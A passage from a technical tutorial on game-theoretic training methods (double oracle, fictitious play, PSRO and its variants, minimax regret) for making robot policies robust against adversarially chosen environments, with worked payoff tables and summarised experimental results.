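|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 × 45 | 32 | 56.8 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| B | 54 × 45 | 328 | 104.2 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| C | 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835.4 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
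| D | 135 × 113 | 32 | 1,266.0 s | 10.2 s | 14 |
| E | 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713.0 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| F | 269 × 226 | 16 | not tried | 39.8 s | 17 |
| G | 269 × 226 | 32 | not tried | 41.1 s | 15 |

On problem E, the direct method took nearly two and a half hours and the loop took 18.3 seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the loop's advantage, because CPLEX was running short of memory on problems C, D and E (the computer had only 512 MB) and the loop's times leave out the overhead of calling the solver. On the smallest grid, the loop was still 30 times faster on problem A and 12 times faster on problem B.

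The double-oracle algorithm beat the single-oracle one on all seven problems, even though its camera oracle tried every placement in turn. The margin was widest where there were many placements. McMahan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of placements the algorithm had to include in the restricted game. In one solution, the adversary could choose among 32 placements but put 99% of the probability on four of them. Finding routes took at least 90% of the running time, so a faster route planner would help more than solving the linear program faster.

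Memory can run out even when the loop needs few passes. In his thesis, McMahan applied the loop to a version of Rhode Island hold'em, a small form of poker, where one strategy takes about 7 MB. He capped each list at 55 strategies and merged the least-used ones into a weighted average. Because a new restricted solution can do badly in the full game, as on the third pass above, the program searched along the line between its current best mixture and the new one instead of adopting the new one outright. It came within $0.20 a game of optimal in 130 minutes, compared with about 110 hours for CPLEX.

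He also compared this modified loop with fictitious play, an older method in which each side replies to the plain average of everything the opponent has played so far. Fictitious play needs no linear program, and on Rhode Island hold'em it established which player had the advantage in 10 minutes, while the loop took 11. On a simplified Texas hold'em, however, the loop got better bounds in less than six minutes than fictitious play did in two hours.

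### Infinitely many environments

Many environment parameters are continuous, such as the width of the gaps in Jestel and colleagues' mazes. The proof above does not apply in these cases, because the loop could keep finding new environments forever. The game may not even have an equilibrium.

Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, showed that an equilibrium in mixtures exists for any number of players under two conditions. Each player's set of options must be compact, which for lists of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its boundary. The payoff must also be continuous, so that a small change to a policy or an environment changes the return only slightly. In the zero-sum case, it then no longer matters who commits first. However, the mixtures may have to spread over infinitely many options.

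The guarantee can fail if the payoff is not continuous. In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe constructed a game in which both players pick a number between 0 and 1 and the payoff jumps along two lines. The maximising player can secure only 1/3 if it commits to a mixture first, but 3/7 if its opponent commits first. A robot's success rate can jump too, for example when a gap becomes narrower than the robot. A game with jumps can still have a value, as Sion and Wolfe's does if every borderline case goes to the same player.

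Programs fit these conditions less well than numeric parameters do, because changing one character in one of COvolve's Python programs can change the whole maze. If both players' programs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them and the proof for finite games applies, but the loop could still take an astronomical number of passes.

*Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) proves that the loop still works under Glicksberg's conditions. The loop stops when the gap $\overline v-\underline v$ is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. For any $\epsilon > 0$, this happens after finitely many passes and gives a pair of finite mixtures from which neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating. With $\epsilon = 0$, the loop may never end, and its mixtures may not converge, since two identical copies of an option can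 keep alternating as the best response. But some subsequence of the mixtures always converges, and every convergent subsequence has an equilibrium as its limit.

The proof uses compactness in place of finiteness. Infinitely many environments can't all stay far apart in a compact space, so the loop eventually finds one very close to an environment already on the list. The current mixture earns at least $v$ in the listed environment and, by continuity, almost $v$ in the new one, so the lower bound is close to $v$. The same reasoning brings the upper bound close to $v$.

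This reasoning also gives a crude limit on the number of passes. Suppose $d$ parameters, each between 0 and 1, describe an environment, and changing all of them by up to 0.1 never changes a policy's return by more than 0.05. Dividing each parameter's range into ten equal parts gives $10^d$ cells. If the mixture's return in a new environment is more than 0.05 below $v$, that environment must lie in a cell with no listed environment, so this can happen at most $10^d$ times. The limit is 100 for two parameters and ten billion for ten. Adam and colleagues leave the actual speed of convergence as an open problem.

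In experiments, the double-oracle loop was often fast. One test game has the payoff $5xy-2x^2-2xy^2-y$, where each player chooses a number between −1 and 1. Both players have infinitely many options, but the equilibrium uses only a few of them. The maximising player always picks 0.2, and its opponent picks 1 with probability 0.78 and −1 with probability 0.22. The loop reached this equilibrium much sooner than fictitious play did.

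The starting lists mattered a good deal in another of their tests, a version of Colonel Blotto in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. With three battlefields, the loop worked much better when it started from the plans that send all forces to a single battlefield than when it started at random. The best replies in this game shift forces by fixed amounts, so a loop that starts on the grid that contains the solution stays on that grid.

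*Multiple Oracle Algorithm to Solve Continuous Games* (2021) extends the loop beyond two-player zero-sum games. It notes that bounds on the number of strategies an equilibrium needs are known only for special classes of continuous games. A designer whose environments have continuous parameters therefore rarely knows in advance how long the lists of policies and environments will have to be.

### How slow the loop can be

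The loop can also take an enormous number of passes on a finite game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) show this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* with a game in which each player names a number from 0 to $n-1$. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to name $n-1$.

Suppose $M$ is the highest number in the opponent's mixture. $M+1$ beats every number in the mixture and earns double points against $M$, while any higher number earns only single points. The best response is therefore never higher than $M+1$, so the highest number on the lists rises by at most one per pass. If the starting numbers are random, the loop must raise the highest number by about a third of the range on average. The gap between the bounds stays large until the end, so stopping early doesn't help.

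Zhang and Sandholm make $n$ exponentially large in a game that is small to describe. The players give their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, without seeing each other's digits. To score the result, the game's state only has to record who is ahead and whether the difference could still be exactly one, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of digits. Thirty digits give more than a billion numbers, and the loop then needs hundreds of millions of passes on average. A building with thirty doors, each open or shut, has just as many layouts, so a compact description of the environments doesn't guarantee a short run.

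The result for this game doesn't depend on how the loop breaks ties, because the best responses are unique. In a variant where the winner always gets 1 point, any number above the opponent's highest is an equally good reply. An oracle that picks the highest number available reaches the equilibrium almost immediately, while one that picks the next number up still has to go through every number along the way. For games in which the players see everything, the lower bounds that Zhang and Sandholm prove for approximate equilibria all rely on unlucky tie-breaking of this kind.

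Ties also cause trouble in practice. If none of the current mazes leads the robot into a side corridor, a policy can be a best response and still behave absurdly there, making it of little use once a later maze does. To avoid this in poker, McMahan always gave a tiny weight to a varied older strategy when computing the opponent's mixture, so that the best response was rewarded for playing sensibly in situations that would otherwise never arise. The equivalent for a robot would be to mix a small share of varied mazes into the ones it trains against.

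Changing the rule for choosing the mixture can't rule out long runs if the rule uses only the payoffs of listed options. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every such rule, including the equilibrium rule and a plain average, and for each $N$, there is a game with $N$ options per player in which the loop either adds all of them or never reaches an equilibrium. These rules fail because they lack the payoffs of unlisted options. For some of these games, a rule that uses payoffs from the full game reaches an equilibrium in about $S+2$ steps, where $S$ is the number of options in the equilibrium mixture. However, the designer of a large game doesn't have those payoffs.

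A practical alternative spends more computation on each addition by training best responses to several different mixtures. It estimates how well the list would hold up against the whole game with each candidate added, then keeps the best candidate. In the reported experiments, this took far fewer additions than earlier methods.

### Why most runs are shorter

Zhang and Sandholm note that the loop usually needs only tens or hundreds of passes, even in games too large to enumerate. One reason is that most options are never a best response to anything a sensible opponent would do. For example, the loop never adds a route that wanders around the building before heading for the goal, or one that crosses its own path.

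Equilibria also tend to use few options. In *Online Double Oracle*, Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove a limit much like Brice and colleagues'. If one player has far more options than the other and the equilibrium is unique, neither player's mixture uses more options than the smaller list contains. But in symmetric games with random payoffs, the equilibrium uses about half of all the options on average, which is a large number when there are millions.

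The loop's speed depends on how quickly best responses lead to the options needed for an approximate equilibrium, and the size of the exact equilibrium is a poor guide to this. In the bigger-number game, each player needs just one option, but the loop has to go through a large part of the list to find it. Conversely, some games with very large equilibria are easy to solve approximately. If one player picks a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it, the exact equilibrium uses all $2^k$ strings. Yet Zhang and Sandholm show that after 200 passes neither player can gain more than 0.01 by deviating, on a scale from −1 to 1.

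The loop can also save computation by solving some restricted games only approximately. Dinh and colleagues shift a little of the mixture's weight after each round towards options that have done well, and add a best response whenever it is new. After $T$ rounds, the error of the average mixtures is of order $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$, where $k$ is the number of options on the longer list. In the worst case, $k$ can grow to the total number of options.

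Their method resets all the weights to be equal whenever a new option is added, which discards what it has learned about the old ones. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new option the weight it would have built up if it had been there from the start. Calculating this weight takes only one evaluation against the average of the opponent's past mixtures. If two existing policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new one would have built up a weight of 3, the next mixture is 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

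This improves the error to order $\sqrt{k/T}$ if the total cost of the insertions grows no faster than $k$, which their measurements support. The bound covers only deviations to options already on the lists, so the designer still needs a best-response search over the full game to check whether an option outside the lists would defeat the mixture.

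## Training the two sides by self-play and reinforcement learning

Dijkstra's algorithm gave the camera-dodging robot an exact best route against any mixture of camera placements. Most robots instead learn by trial and error. After a million episodes, such a robot has a policy that does well in the current mazes but is probably not optimal, and the search for a maze where it does badly is just as approximate. Researchers have replaced exact best responses with training in several ways, which differ mainly in what each side trains against.

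### Self-play and its cycles

In simple self-play, each side keeps one current version and trains it against the other side's latest version. This requires no stored lists or payoff matrix, but training can cycle. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock. Its opponent learns to play paper, so the first player switches to scissors, the opponent switches to rock, and the first player learns paper. Each round of training looks successful because the new version beats the one it trained against. Yet any version, played alone, loses every game to an opponent that has trained against it, and training never reaches the equilibrium, which is to play each move with probability 1/3.

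Mazes can have the same structure. Suppose a robot must commit to one of three corridors before it can see which one contains an obstacle. If it learns to go left, the adversary puts the obstacle on the left, and when it switches to the middle, the adversary moves the obstacle there. The latest policy therefore always has a worst-case success rate of zero, while a robot that picks a corridor uniformly at random gets through two times in three wherever the obstacle is.

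Smaller learning steps don't solve the problem. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some learning methods can't represent random choices. Policy-gradient methods can, because they adjust the probability of each action to increase reward, but in plain self-play they generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically.

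In 2017, Lerrel Pinto and colleagues made simulated walking robots more robust by training them against an adversary, a second neural network that pushed on the robot's body during the episode and received the negative of the robot's reward. They alternated between the two networks, training one while holding the other fixed. The robots handled changes in mass and friction better than robots trained without an adversary.

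Three years later, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues found that new adversaries could easily exploit a policy trained against a single one. They trained several adversaries from different random starting points and drew one at random for each episode, which gave policies that were harder to exploit. However, all the adversaries kept learning, so an old attack could still disappear from the group, and the policy could then lose its ability to handle that attack.

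### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, which McMahan compared with his double-oracle loop, prevents this forgetting by training each side against the average of all the opponent's past play. In the rock-paper-scissors run below, both players start with rock, then reply to that average each round, keeping their current move when the best replies tie. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Rounds | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply's average gain |
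|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

The players still cycle through the moves, in runs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 rounds. But each run makes up a smaller share of the history than the one before, so the average drifts towards equal thirds. The gain from the best reply falls to 0.026 after 1,000 rounds and to 0.01 after about 6,700. A computer can play that many rounds quickly if each is a single move, but the method is far too slow if each round is a full reinforcement learning run. Once all three moves are on the lists, the double-oracle loop solves the same game exactly.

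To play the average, the operator has to store every past version and draw one per episode. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) avoids this by training two networks for each player. One learns a best response, and the other learns to imitate the first one's behaviour over all of training. This method, neural fictitious self-play, learned a full-scale poker game from scratch and was competitive with superhuman programs.

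### Regularised self-play

It is also possible to keep a single network per player and damp the cycle. Magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method from 2023, updates the policy $\pi_t$ by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A)\;-\;\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\;-\;\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The first term raises the reward, the second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference $\rho$, such as uniform random choice, and the third keeps the step small. In rock-paper-scissors, the pull towards uniform play turns the cycle into a spiral that ends with each move played a third of the time. In most games, the policy ends up only near the equilibrium, and it gets closer when $\alpha$ is small.

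Rudolph and colleagues point out that PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, has terms that play much the same roles. They suspected that it had a bad reputation in games mainly because researchers had tuned it poorly, in particular by rewarding randomness too little. They tested this with over 7,000 training runs on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Neither neural fictitious self-play nor a reinforcement learning version of the double-oracle loop outperformed PPO and its relatives.

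These results are strong evidence against keeping a population of policies by default. But both players in these games choose from a short list of actions at each move, which suits policy-gradient training. An environment player that writes a program or lays out a whole maze at once may be much harder to train this way.

### Policy-space response oracles

The reinforcement learning version of the double-oracle loop is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for any number of players, each with a growing population of policies. With a policy player and an environment player, it works like this:

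1. Run every listed policy in every listed environment and record the average returns in the payoff matrix. After the first pass, only the new entries need filling in.
2. Compute a mixture for each side from the matrix.
3. Train a new policy, drawing an environment from the environment mixture before each episode. Train or search for a new environment against policies drawn from the policy mixture.
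4. Add both to the lists and go back to step 1.

Step 3 can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for training because the opponent's mixture stays fixed. For the policy player, this training is domain randomisation with probabilities set by the opponent's mixture instead of by a designer.

Lanctot and colleagues call the procedure in step 2 a meta-strategy solver and leave the choice of solver open. An equilibrium solver gives the double-oracle loop, and equal weights give fictitious play. If all the weight goes to the newest listed opponent, each side replies only to the last finished version. If it goes to the opponent that is still learning, the result is simple self-play.

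For the same reason that McMahan mixed an older strategy into his poker opponents, they recommend giving every listed option some weight. Their own solver, projected replicator dynamics, does this in small steps. If $A$ is the payoff matrix, $x$ the policy mixture and $y$ the environment mixture, the weight of policy $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=x_k\left[(Ay)_k-x^{\top}\!Ay\right],$$

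so policies that do better than the mixture's average gain weight. After each step, the solver raises any weight that has fallen below a floor of $\gamma/(K+1)$, where $K+1$ is the number of options, counting the one in training. In their poker tests, a large exploration share, $\gamma=0.4$, brought the players closest to equilibrium.

Solver design is still an open question. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the solver's code, and kept the versions that lowered exploitability on four training games. The model could write separate solvers for choosing what to train against and for choosing the final mixture. The resulting solver was competitive with the best human-designed solvers across 18 games, but parts of it were tailored to the training games, and a simplified version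 did better on new ones.

In the original PSRO experiments, training against a population of policies made agents rely less on one opponent's habits. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents by simple self-play in a laser-tag game on a small grid, using different random seeds, then swapped the partners. The two agents' combined reward averaged 30.44 for pairs that had trained together and 20.03 for pairs that had not, a loss of 34%. On a larger map the loss was 72%. With a parallel version of PSRO that trained ten levels of policies, the losses fell to 5.5% on the small map and 15% on the larger one. Using only the top-level policy on the small map, instead of the mixture, gave a loss of 14.7%.

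In Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, PSRO improved faster than neural fictitious self-play at first but levelled off at a higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues attribute this to PSRO drawing one complete policy before the game starts, whereas the imitation network in neural fictitious self-play can learn separate probabilities for every decision, including rare ones late in the game.

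### What survives approximate best responses

The guarantee over the listed environments still holds even if the listed policies aren't best responses to anything, because the linear program uses only the payoff matrix. Adding a policy still can't lower the value of the restricted game, and adding an environment still can't raise it. Sampling error in the matrix affects these results as it did before.

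The bounds on the full game survive only if the size of the training error is known. Suppose that the environment search always gets within $\varepsilon_\theta$ of the worst environment and policy training within $\varepsilon_\pi$ of the best policy. If $\hat{\underline v}$ and $\hat{\overline v}$ are the bounds computed from these replies, then

$$\hat{\underline v}-\varepsilon_\theta\ \le\ v^*\ \le\ \hat{\overline v}+\varepsilon_\pi .$$

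Reinforcement learning rarely provides such an $\varepsilon$. If the trained adversary finds a maze in which the mixture succeeds 55% of the time, the true worst-case success rate is at most 55%, but it could be 40% if the adversary missed a harder maze.

The proof that the loop ends at an equilibrium also fails. The loop may stop too soon, or it may keep adding near-copies of the same behaviour, so the lists grow without getting better. To check a finished run, researchers train extra opponents. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) trained three per player from different random starts, each with twice the usual number of episodes, and reported the strongest.

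### Mixtures that get worse, and Anytime PSRO

Even with perfect best responses, a PSRO mixture can become more exploitable from one iteration to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves. The entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

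If both lists contain only A, the best reply is B, which wins 1. PSRO adds B and solves the game between A and B, where the equilibrium is to always play B. But C wins 2 against B, so exploitability doubles. PSRO's equilibrium calculation didn't include C because C wasn't on the lists. In a nine-move version of the game, exploitability rises in every iteration except the last.

Designers usually stop PSRO long before it converges, when the latest mixture may have a lower worst-case score than an earlier one. McMahan's remedy was to keep the best mixture found so far, but that requires a reliable worst-case score for every mixture, which is hard to get from partly trained adversaries.

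Anytime PSRO changes how the mixture is chosen. It still uses only listed policies, but it scores each mixture against every allowed environment, listed or not:

$$g(\Pi)=\max_{p\in\Delta(\Pi)}\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ U(p,\theta),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi)$ contains all mixtures of the policies on the list $\Pi$. A longer list only gives the maximisation more to choose from, so $g$ can't fall. With A and B on the list, the best mixture plays A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. The most any reply can win against it is 2/3, down from 1 when A was alone.

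Searching all environments for every candidate mixture would take far too long, so the method trains an adversary and adjusts the mixture's weights at the same time, without needing a payoff matrix. The adversary learns for a few steps against the current mixture. Then the method multiplies each policy's weight by $e^{\eta u_i}$, where $u_i$ is that policy's recent average return against the adversary and $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. McAleer and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 and averaged returns over the last 1,000 episodes in which each policy had played.

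If the adversary is an exact best response at every step and the weights end up within $\varepsilon$ of the best available, exploitability never rises by more than $2\varepsilon$ between iterations. There is no such guarantee with a partly trained adversary, but exploitability usually stayed level or fell in the experiments. Anytime PSRO improved on PSRO most clearly in a game with continuous actions, where its exploitability was lower throughout and PSRO needed about five million episodes just to get back to the exploitability of its random starting policy. In Leduc poker with deep reinforcement learning, the two performed about equally well, though Anytime PSRO improved more smoothly.

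The method may get stuck if the best reply it finds is already on the list while another, equally good reply is not. The exact version avoids this by always choosing a new reply, but that rule is hard to impose on a reinforcement learning run. In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) also found that Anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than PSRO's in a tiny version of Battleship. They suspect that Anytime PSRO's iterations were too short for the weights to settle.

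### Adding a policy that randomises

A method that never gets worse can still improve slowly. Suppose rock-paper-scissors is extended to 50 moves, each of which beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with the rest. The equilibrium gives all 50 moves equal weight, so a method that adds one deterministic reply at a time has to add them all. Adding a single policy that picks evenly among the moves would reach the equilibrium in one step.

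In *Self-Play PSRO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) try to learn something close to that policy. While the adversary trains against the mixture, an extra policy trains against the adversary, partly by reusing the same episodes. Because the adversary keeps changing, the extra policy learns many different replies in turn. At the end of the iteration, the method adds their average to the list along with the usual best response. An imitation network can store the average, as in neural fictitious self-play.

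This worked best early in training. In Leduc poker, Battleship and a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors, exploitability was much lower than with PSRO or Anytime PSRO from the first iteration. After five iterations of the repeated game, the averaged policies had much more weight in the mixture than the best responses. The gain depended on adjusting the mixture during training. When the mixture stayed fixed, the adversary settled on one reply and the extra policy settled on one answer to it, so the average was just another deterministic policy.

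Later in training, the extra policy can hinder progress, because good weights are harder to find while one of the options keeps changing. Self-Play PSRO tends to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues therefore switch to Anytime PSRO after some iterations, but they have no principled rule for when to switch.

### Diversity and population exploitability

Another way to improve the list is to reward new policies for differing from the old ones. PSD-PSRO, for example, adds a bonus to the training objective based on the KL divergence between policies, which can stop training from producing near copies. But a policy that makes a robot spin on the spot is also very different from every navigation policy on the list, and adding it would not help.

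A better measure is how far the whole list falls short. Zhang and colleagues use population exploitability, the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the listed policies can reach when the opponent may use the full game:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\Pi)=\min_{\sigma\in\Delta(\Pi)}\ \epsilon(\sigma),$$

where $\epsilon(\sigma)$ is the exploitability of mixture $\sigma$, averaged over the two players. In the three-move game, the list containing only A scores 1. Adding B lowers this to 2/3, while adding C lowers it to 0. Both moves are different from A, and B is the best reply to it, yet C is far more useful.

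Their method, Global PSRO, tests several candidates before adding one and ranks them by this measure. In each round it forms 16 mixtures of the listed policies, one from the equilibrium solver and the rest at random. A single network takes each mixture as input and learns a reply to it. A second network acts as the opponent while the method estimates the population exploitability that each reply would leave. The method adds the reply with the best score, together with the opponent's answer to the new mixture. If the estimated mixture gives a candidate little weight, the method penalizes that candidate's score, because a low estimate may then be due to a poorly trained opponent.

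The method still can't find every useful policy immediately. Starting from A alone, it can only generate B as a reply. But once both are on the list, C is the best reply to any mixture that plays A less than two thirds of the time, so the method soon finds C by replying to random mixtures.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on Goofspiel, a bidding game, with 13 cards per player. Each method had the same total number of simulation steps, and lower scores are better.

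| Method | Population exploitability after 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture, with diversity bonus | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, equal weights, with diversity bonus | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| Best baseline with a shared network | 0.244 | 0.132 |
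| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

The diversity bonus helped in the long run when the mixture had equal weights, but not when it was an equilibrium. Global PSRO's final score was about a third of the best alternative's (lower is better). Sharing one network among many policies may explain part of this advantage, but the baseline that also did this finished well behind. Replacing the selection step with a random choice among the same candidates made performance much worse, while using exact scores instead of estimates improved it only a little. In three-card Kuhn poker, ordinary PSRO with an equilibrium mixture did slightly better than Global PSRO.

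### Reusing episodes for both sides

In standard PSRO, each player trains on its own set of episodes. Bighashdel and colleagues instead record one set of episodes in which all players act according to their current mixtures, and train every player's new policy on it. With two players, this halves the number of training episodes.

However, the record covers only what the current mixtures do, so it gives no evidence about how well a move works if neither player ever tries it. This made little difference in Kuhn poker, where the recorded games cover every situation, but it stalled progress in Leduc poker. Three remedies helped. The first and most cautious keeps the old behaviour wherever there is too little data. The second adds exploration while recording, using either random moves or moves from the new policy as it learns. The third returns to separate training every tenth or thirtieth iteration.

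Using the new policy's own moves half the time worked best. Over 100 iterations of Leduc poker, with 10,000 episodes per training run, this came close to PSRO's accuracy with one million training episodes instead of two million. Adding separate training every tenth iteration matched PSRO with 1.1 million episodes. In three simulated control tasks, the shared version with this kind of exploration did about as well as PSRO, and both did better than two standard methods that train agents without a population.

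If the players explore with probability $\delta$, payoffs span a range $R$, and each training run gets within $\varepsilon$ of a best response to the explored mixture, then no player can gain more than $\varepsilon+2R\delta$ by deviating from the final mixture. This bound is loose. For success rates, $R=1$, so exploring 10% of the time adds 0.2 to the bound. Exploring 50% of the time, the setting that worked best, adds 1, which is already the largest possible gain, so the bound guarantees nothing.

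The saving also depends on the adversary acting during the episode, for example by pushing the robot. If the adversary instead chooses a maze before the episode starts, records from earlier mazes can help train the next policy, but they don't show how the current policies would do in a new one.

### Choosing a method

The costs depend on how many policies the designer keeps. Suppose each side starts with one option and ends with $K$.

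| Method | Training runs with new episodes | Payoff entries | What the operator runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised self-play | One joint run | None | The latest policy |
| Fictitious play | $2(K-1)$ | None | The average of past policies |
| PSRO | $2(K-1)$ | $K^2$ | A mixture from the payoff matrix |
| Anytime PSRO | $2(K-1)$ | None | A mixture learned during training |
| Self-Play PSRO | $K-1$, plus training on reused episodes | None | A mixture learned during training |
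| Global PSRO | $2(K-1)$ | $K^2$ | A mixture of the selected policies |
| PSRO with shared episodes | $K-1$ | $K^2$ | A mixture from the payoff matrix |

For Leduc poker, McAleer and colleagues used 100,000 episodes per training run and 3,000 per payoff entry. At those rates, a PSRO run that ends with 30 options per side needs 5.8 million episodes for training and 2.7 million for the payoff matrix. With 100 options per side, training needs 19.8 million and the matrix 30 million. The matrix starts to need more episodes than training at 66 options per side. Their comparisons left the matrix episodes out of PSRO's total, so they understate how many episodes Anytime PSRO saves.

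Regularised self-play is the sensible first choice when the operator wants a single policy and a neural network can play the environment's side, such as by choosing forces or placing obstacles one at a time. After training, the designer should freeze the policy and train several new adversaries against it. If they do much better than the adversary it trained with, the policy has learned to beat only that opponent, and it is worth training a population.

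It is better to start with a population when environments come from a search or a program generator, because these produce separate mazes and leave a policy-gradient method nothing to adjust. A population also suits cases where the robot must never lose the ability to handle an old failure, since the maze where it failed stays in the payoff matrix and is used to evaluate every later mixture. PSRO is the simplest option while the lists are short. Anytime PSRO is better if training may have to stop early or each payoff entry takes many episodes to estimate, but its adversary must be able to search for new environments while the weights are changing.

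## Paying the environment player in return or in regret

In every version of the loop so far, the environment player has received the negative of the policy's return. This keeps the game zero-sum and requires only the payoff matrix. But it rewards the environment player at least as much for a maze that no robot could solve as for one that exposes a weakness in this robot. The main alternative is to reward it with regret, which is the best possible policy's return in an environment minus the policy's own return there.

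### A maze with no way through

Take the two policies and two environments from the first hand-solved example and add a maze whose goal is walled off.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Walled-off goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Policy 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Policy 1 with 5/12, policy 2 with 7/12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

Every policy scores 0 in the new maze, so the value of the game drops from 0.55 to 0 and every mixture of policies becomes optimal, including the ones that were worst before. The environment player puts all its probability on this maze, so the next policy trains only there and has nothing to learn. Both bounds on the value are also 0, so the double-oracle loop stops at a true equilibrium, even though the game is useless for training.

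Using the second linear program, which chooses among optimal mixtures, to break the tie helps only a little. With a guarantee of 0, its constraint excludes nothing, so the designer is choosing by a plain average over the listed environments, which is the same for both policies in this table.

An adversary can also make a task impossible by applying forces rather than building walls. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot against an adversary that twisted its joints. Over 300 training iterations, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's to equal to it. At full strength, the adversary rewarded for low return drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

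### A small gain for a large loss

A designer can delete unsolvable mazes, and COvolve checks that an environment is solvable before accepting it. But the worst-case rule can still lead to a bad choice when every environment is solvable. The next table includes the best policy for each environment, so its regrets are exact.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
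| Policy 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Policy 1 with 8/9, policy 2 with 1/9 | 0.911 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

Any weight on policy 1 lowers the return in environment 2, which is already the worse one. Maximizing the worst-case return therefore means playing only policy 2, which returns 0.8 less than policy 1 in environment 1 and 0.1 more in environment 2.

The minimax-regret rule, which Dennis and colleagues trace to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, looks instead for

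$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}U(\pi',\theta)-U(\pi,\theta)\Big].$$

If $p$ is the probability of policy 1, the mixture's regret is $0.8(1-p)$ in environment 1 and $0.1p$ in environment 2. The two are equal, at about 0.089, when $p = 8/9$. In the walled-off maze, the best possible return is 0, so every policy has zero regret and the environment player gains nothing by choosing it.

The linear program hardly changes. If $b_j$ is the best achievable return in environment $j$, the designer solves

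$$\min_{p,\,u}\ u\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i\,m_{ij}\ \ge\ b_j-u\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_i p_i=1,\qquad p_i\ge 0.$$

Each environment gets its own target, and $u$ is the largest shortfall from any target. If all the targets equal $b$, this is the original program with $v = b - u$, and both rules choose the same mixtures. The rules can differ only when some environments allow higher returns than others.

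If regret is measured against the best specialist in each column, the minimax-regret mixture of Jestel and colleagues' four specialists draws the maze specialist with probability 0.24 and the tile specialist with probability 0.76. It succeeds in 62.8% of mazes and 81.1% of tile maps. The worst-case mixture succeeds in 67.2% of each, so switching to minimax regret lowers success by 4.4 percentage points in mazes, where all the specialists struggle, and raises it by 13.9 points in tile maps, where one of them does well.

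Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret has a further advantage when outcomes fall clearly into success and failure. If the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class, and some policy succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then any minimax-regret policy does so too. This is because a policy that succeeds wherever possible always has regret smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails in a solvable environment has regret at least as large as the gap.

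Neither maximising the worst-case return nor maximising the average return ensures this. In one of the paper's examples, policy A scores 0 in both environments, while policy B scores 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule picks A, which never succeeds. In another example, one policy scores 75 in all five environments, which counts as success, while each of five others scores 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth. With the environments weighted equally, each of those five averages 80, so maximising the average leads to a policy that fails in one environment.

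### PAIRED

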